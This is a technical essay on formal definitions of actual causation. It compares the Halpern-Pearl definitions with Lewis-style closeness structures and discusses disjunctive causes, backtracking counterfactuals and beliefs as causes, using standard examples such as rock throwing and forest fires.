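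The forest fire that either lightning or a match could start shows why this "or" is necessary. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match are together a cause. But the closest worlds where their conjunction is false lack only one of them, so the forest still burns. If C is "both or neither", the conjunction can be false only if both are missing, and then there is no fire. Without "or" statements, the lightning and the match would not be a cause, either separately or together.

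The second theorem holds only if the printed conditions are changed in two small ways. First, ¬A ∧ C must be true at some world. Otherwise we could choose A itself as C, and since A can't be both true and false, the counterfactual would hold automatically and every fact would pass AC2′. Second, AC3′ must compare A only with conjunctions of events. In the earlier example, a company dumped 100 kilograms of pollutant in the river and could have dumped 50 or none. Without the restriction, "it dumped 100" could be compared with the weaker statement "it dumped 100 or 50", which passes AC2′ because the fish survive if the company dumps nothing. Dumping 100 kilograms would then fail AC3′, although it is a cause under the modified definition.

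### Which facts may we hold fixed?

The results depend heavily on what C is allowed to be. Halpern and Pass pointed out that if C can be any "or" statement, the definition becomes trivial. Suppose a streetlamp was on around the corner when Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Let C be "the lamp was on or the bottle did not shatter", which is true because the lamp was on. If the lamp had been off and C had still been true, the bottle would not have shattered. The definition therefore counts the lamp being on as a cause of the shattering, and by the same reasoning it counts almost any other event that happened.

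Yablo's example of the rain in Paris and the bank in Tokyo relied on the same trick. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* uses the term "de facto dependence" for dependence with the right things held fixed, and treats the choice of those things as a separate question. Halpern and Pass answered that question only for definitions meant to agree with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

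Halpern and Pass also considered barring "or" statements from C altogether. Suppose Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. By the modified definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead, which would have prevented the explosion. Without "or" statements, the verdict depends on what he does in the closest worlds where he stays. If he knows the code, he enters it, so his running away is a cause. If he doesn't know it, he enters a wrong code, so his running away is not a cause. They thought this arguably more reasonable.

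They preferred the modified definition's verdict when the code is very short, say one digit, and Bob can try repeatedly. I think the difference comes from the closeness order. If he tries one digit after another in the closest worlds, he defuses the bomb, and his running away is a cause even without "or" statements. If he has only one try and the ten closest worlds each have him trying a different digit, the bomb explodes in nine of them, so it is false that the bomb would not have exploded if he had not run away.

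In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, Rosella and Sprenger (2023) assign a probability to a counterfactual whose if-clause contains an "or". They average over the altered models that make the "or" true, giving more weight to those closer to the original. If all codes are equally close, "had Bob entered some code, the bomb would not have exploded" has probability 1/10 when the code has one digit and 1/10¹⁰⁰ when it has a hundred.

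Barring "or" statements also has a drawback: a forest fire that either lightning or arson could start would lose its joint cause. Halpern and Pass were exploring a compromise that allows "or" statements whose alternatives are all normal. This would suit both cases, since a day with neither lightning nor arson is normal and guessing a 100-digit code is not.

### Backtracking

An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it, but the closest world in a Lewis structure may also differ upstream. Philosophers use the term "backtracking" for counterfactuals that change the past or the background in this way. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen et al., 2022) defines backtracking in a causal model as keeping the equations and changing the exogenous variables, with a preference for small changes. In the paper's example, X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃. We observe X = 1, Y = 2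 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | U₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention sets it | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| U₂ was different | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| U₁ was different | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both were different | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The intervention gives one answer, while backtracking gives several unless we add a measure of which background change is smallest.

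Halpern and Pass applied this to the rock-throwing example. Let the exogenous variable U be 11 if both children throw and 00 if neither does, and suppose that the closest world to the actual one has U = 00. Then if Billy had not thrown, Suzy would not have thrown either, and the bottle would have survived. Billy's throw therefore counts as a cause of the shattering. To avoid this result, they added U = 11 to C. In the closest world where U = 11 and Billy doesn't throw, Suzy still throws and the bottle shatters.

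To forbid backtracking, however, we have to require every permitted C to include U = 11. Merely allowing C to include it isn't enough, because AC2′ requires only one fact that works, and in this structure Billy's throw passes with no extra fact.

Halpern and Pass saw it as a benefit that one definition covers both the backtracking and non-backtracking readings, and psychologists have found that people switch between them. But the backtracking reading makes Billy's throw a cause of the bottle shattering, which is plainly wrong, since his rock never touched the bottle. His throw is only evidence that Suzy threw. The example supports the view of the philosopher James Woodward, quoted by von Kügelgen and colleagues, that backtracking counterfactuals suit diagnosis and questions about how the past would have had to differ, while non-backtracking ones suit questions about what causes what.

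### Rules instead of interventions

In the structures so far, the modeller supplies the closeness order. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the order in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*. Each of their worlds has a set of facts and a set of causal rules that the facts obey, such as "Suzy's rock hits if and only if she throws". One world is at least as close as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A broken rule corresponds to what Lewis called a small miracle.

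They stated a theorem for acyclic models with yes-or-no variables. With the exogenous facts unchanged, A is a cause of B under the modified definition exactly when

- A is true,
- if every event in A had gone the other way, B might have been false, and
- however we change only some of the events in A, B would still have been true.

"Might" means that B is false in at least one of the closest worlds. Nobody has to search for variables to freeze, because the closeness order does this. Suppose Suzy had not thrown, although she had decided to. The closest worlds include these:

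| World | Rules broken | Facts changed | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy's rock hits | for ST | ST, SH, BH | shatters |
| Billy's rock misses | for ST and BH | ST, SH, BS | survives |
| Billy doesn't throw | for ST and BT | ST, BT, SH, BS | survives |

Of the three worlds where Suzy does not throw, the one where Billy's rock hits keeps the most rules, but the other two keep the fact that his rock did not hit, so none is closer than another. The bottle might therefore have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The closest world where Billy does not throw breaks only the rule for his throw and changes no other fact. The bottle still shatters in that world, so his throw is not a cause.

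The last row of the table is a counterexample to the theorem as printed. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy might not have thrown either, so by the same test her throw is a cause of his. But her throw cannot affect his in the model, and none of the Halpern-Pearl definitions makes it a cause of his. The theorem fails because a closest world may break the rule for BT and also change the value of BT, whereas the modified definition overrides other variables only to keep them at their actual values.

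The theorem holds if we consider only worlds where every variable outside A either follows its rule or keeps its actual value. But those are exactly the worlds we can reach by changing A and freezing some other variables, so this restriction implicitly reintroduces interventions.

The computational gain is also smaller than it looks. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues called their encoding of cause checking close to optimal because the problem is Σ₂-complete. That holds for the original definition, but under the modified one the problem is only D₁-complete.

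*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about another framework, which includes structural equation models as a special case. In this framework, we can ask whether a specific outcome had an effect in the situation we observed. The paper argues that this notion of effect differs irreconcilably from actual causation, despite the resemblance, and its appendix defines an actual cause separately.

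### Causes with an "or"

Sartorio's *Disjunctive causes* begins with a natural presumption against such causes, since events have places and times, but it is unclear where or when "one event or the other" would take place. Her argument for disjunctive causes uses a train that is heading for a person on the track. Flipper flips a switch that sends the train onto the left-hand track. Reconnecter repairs a gap in the right-hand track, which the train would otherwise have taken. The tracks meet again before they reach the person, who dies. If either had acted alone, that act would have caused the death. Since both acted, Sartorio argued, each act prevented the other from causing the death, and the person died because at least one of them acted.

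If F and R stand for the two acts and D for the death, then D = F ∨ R. Under the updated definition each act is a cause, and under the modified one they are a cause together. Günther changed the updated definition so that the cause is "F or R" and neither act is a cause by itself. On his account, "if F or R had happened, D would have happened" requires D to happen in all three cases: both acts, only F, and only R. A disjunctive cause must then meet these conditions:

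- All the events in it happened.
- Without any of them, the outcome would have failed, perhaps under a contingency.
- With any one or more of them, the outcome would still have happened, even after the checks in AC2(bᵘ).
- No further event can join the list without violating the other conditions.

The train example has the same equation as the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, so on this account neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire, but "the lightning or the match" did. In the vote that Mr B won by 11 to 0, any six of his votes joined by "or" are a cause. The modified definition picks out the same sets of events in all three cases but joins the events in each set with "and".

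The definition of Halpern and Pass also applies to "or" statements, but this creates a problem for AC3′. "Flipper flipped or Reconnecter reconnected" passes AC2′ even without C, since the person survives if neither acts. If AC3′ compares causes with "or" statements, the conjunction of the two acts is no longer minimal, and the verdict agrees with Günther's. But Suzy's throw is no longer minimal either, because the weaker statement "Suzy threw or the streetlamp was on" passes AC2′ with C as the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. We can weaken almost any cause by adding an irrelevant event like this. If AC3′ instead compares causes only with conjunctions, Suzy's throw is a cause again, but so is "Suzy threw or the streetlamp was on".

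Günther's definition excludes the streetlamp because each event in the list must be enough for the outcome, and a lit lamp doesn't break a bottle when nobody throws. It also excludes "Suzy threw or Billy threw", because if only Billy throws and we reset BH to its actual value, 0, the bottle survives. So disjunctive causes seem to need a sufficiency condition like the one the modified definition dropped.

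### Beliefs as causes

Halpern and Pass built no model for their claim that Alice would take the vaccine if she believed that it was effective, but a small one shows what their definition requires. Let e mean that the vaccine is effective, so that □e is true if Alice believes this. In fact she doesn't believe it, and she doesn't take the vaccine. There are two other worlds:

- At v₁ she believes that it is effective and takes it.
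- At v₂ she believes that it is effective, but a fear of needles stops her.

If v₁ is closer to the actual world than v₂, the counterfactual is true, and her lack of belief is a cause of her not taking the vaccine. If v₂ is closer, or the two are equally close, the counterfactual is false. If Alice is not afraid of needles, we can include that fact in C. This excludes v₂, so her lack of belief is a cause whichever world is closer.

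In a causal model, an equation would link the belief to the action. Here the modeller puts the same information into the closeness order, and the definition itself does not specify how beliefs lead to actions. The order must also determine whether Alice's belief changes because the worlds she considers possible are different or because she stops considering some of them possible. A Lewis structure can represent either, since each world can have its own accessible worlds.

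Halpern and Pass can treat a possibility as a cause directly, by using ◇rain itself as A. Ding and colleagues had to turn "it may rain" into a conjunction of facts about several futures, and their rule failed when one of those futures had rain in London while Alice was elsewhere. That future makes no difference to Halpern and Pass's verdict. Provided that Alice still packs only if it may rain while she is there, she leaves the umbrella at home in the closest world where she considers rain impossible, so the possibility of rain is a cause. However, the two theorems cover only causes that are events, so they don't guarantee sensible verdicts about beliefs. Those verdicts depend on how worlds are ordered by closeness.

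### Explanation without equations

Halpern and Pass adapted the definition of explanation in the same way. The epistemic state K is now a set of worlds, and conditions EX1(b) to EX4 carry over almost unchanged as EX1(b)′ to EX4′. EX1(b)′ uses A > B in place of an intervention, and EX2′ rules out A if a weaker statement would suffice. The main change is in EX1(a)′, which requires that at every world in K where A and B are true, B has a cause D such that A and D each imply some statement E that is not a logical truth. E replaces the shared conjunct in the original EX1(a). When the two rocks land together, for example, the cause of the shattering is both throws, but Suzy's throw still explains it, and E is the fact that she threw. Halpern and Pass proved that these conditions agree with the original ones in causal models and in matching Lewis structures, with the same permitted facts as before.

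Once again, the agreement depends on restricting "or" statements. For the agent who knows that Suzy's rock would be faster but not who threw, Billy's throw does not explain the shattering under the original definition. But if E can be "Suzy threw or Billy threw", his throw satisfies EX1(a)′, since either throw implies E. EX2′ then rules out each throw as an explanation in favour of the weaker statement that at least one of the children threw. That weaker statement is a trivial explanation by EX4′, because the agent could infer it from the broken bottle.
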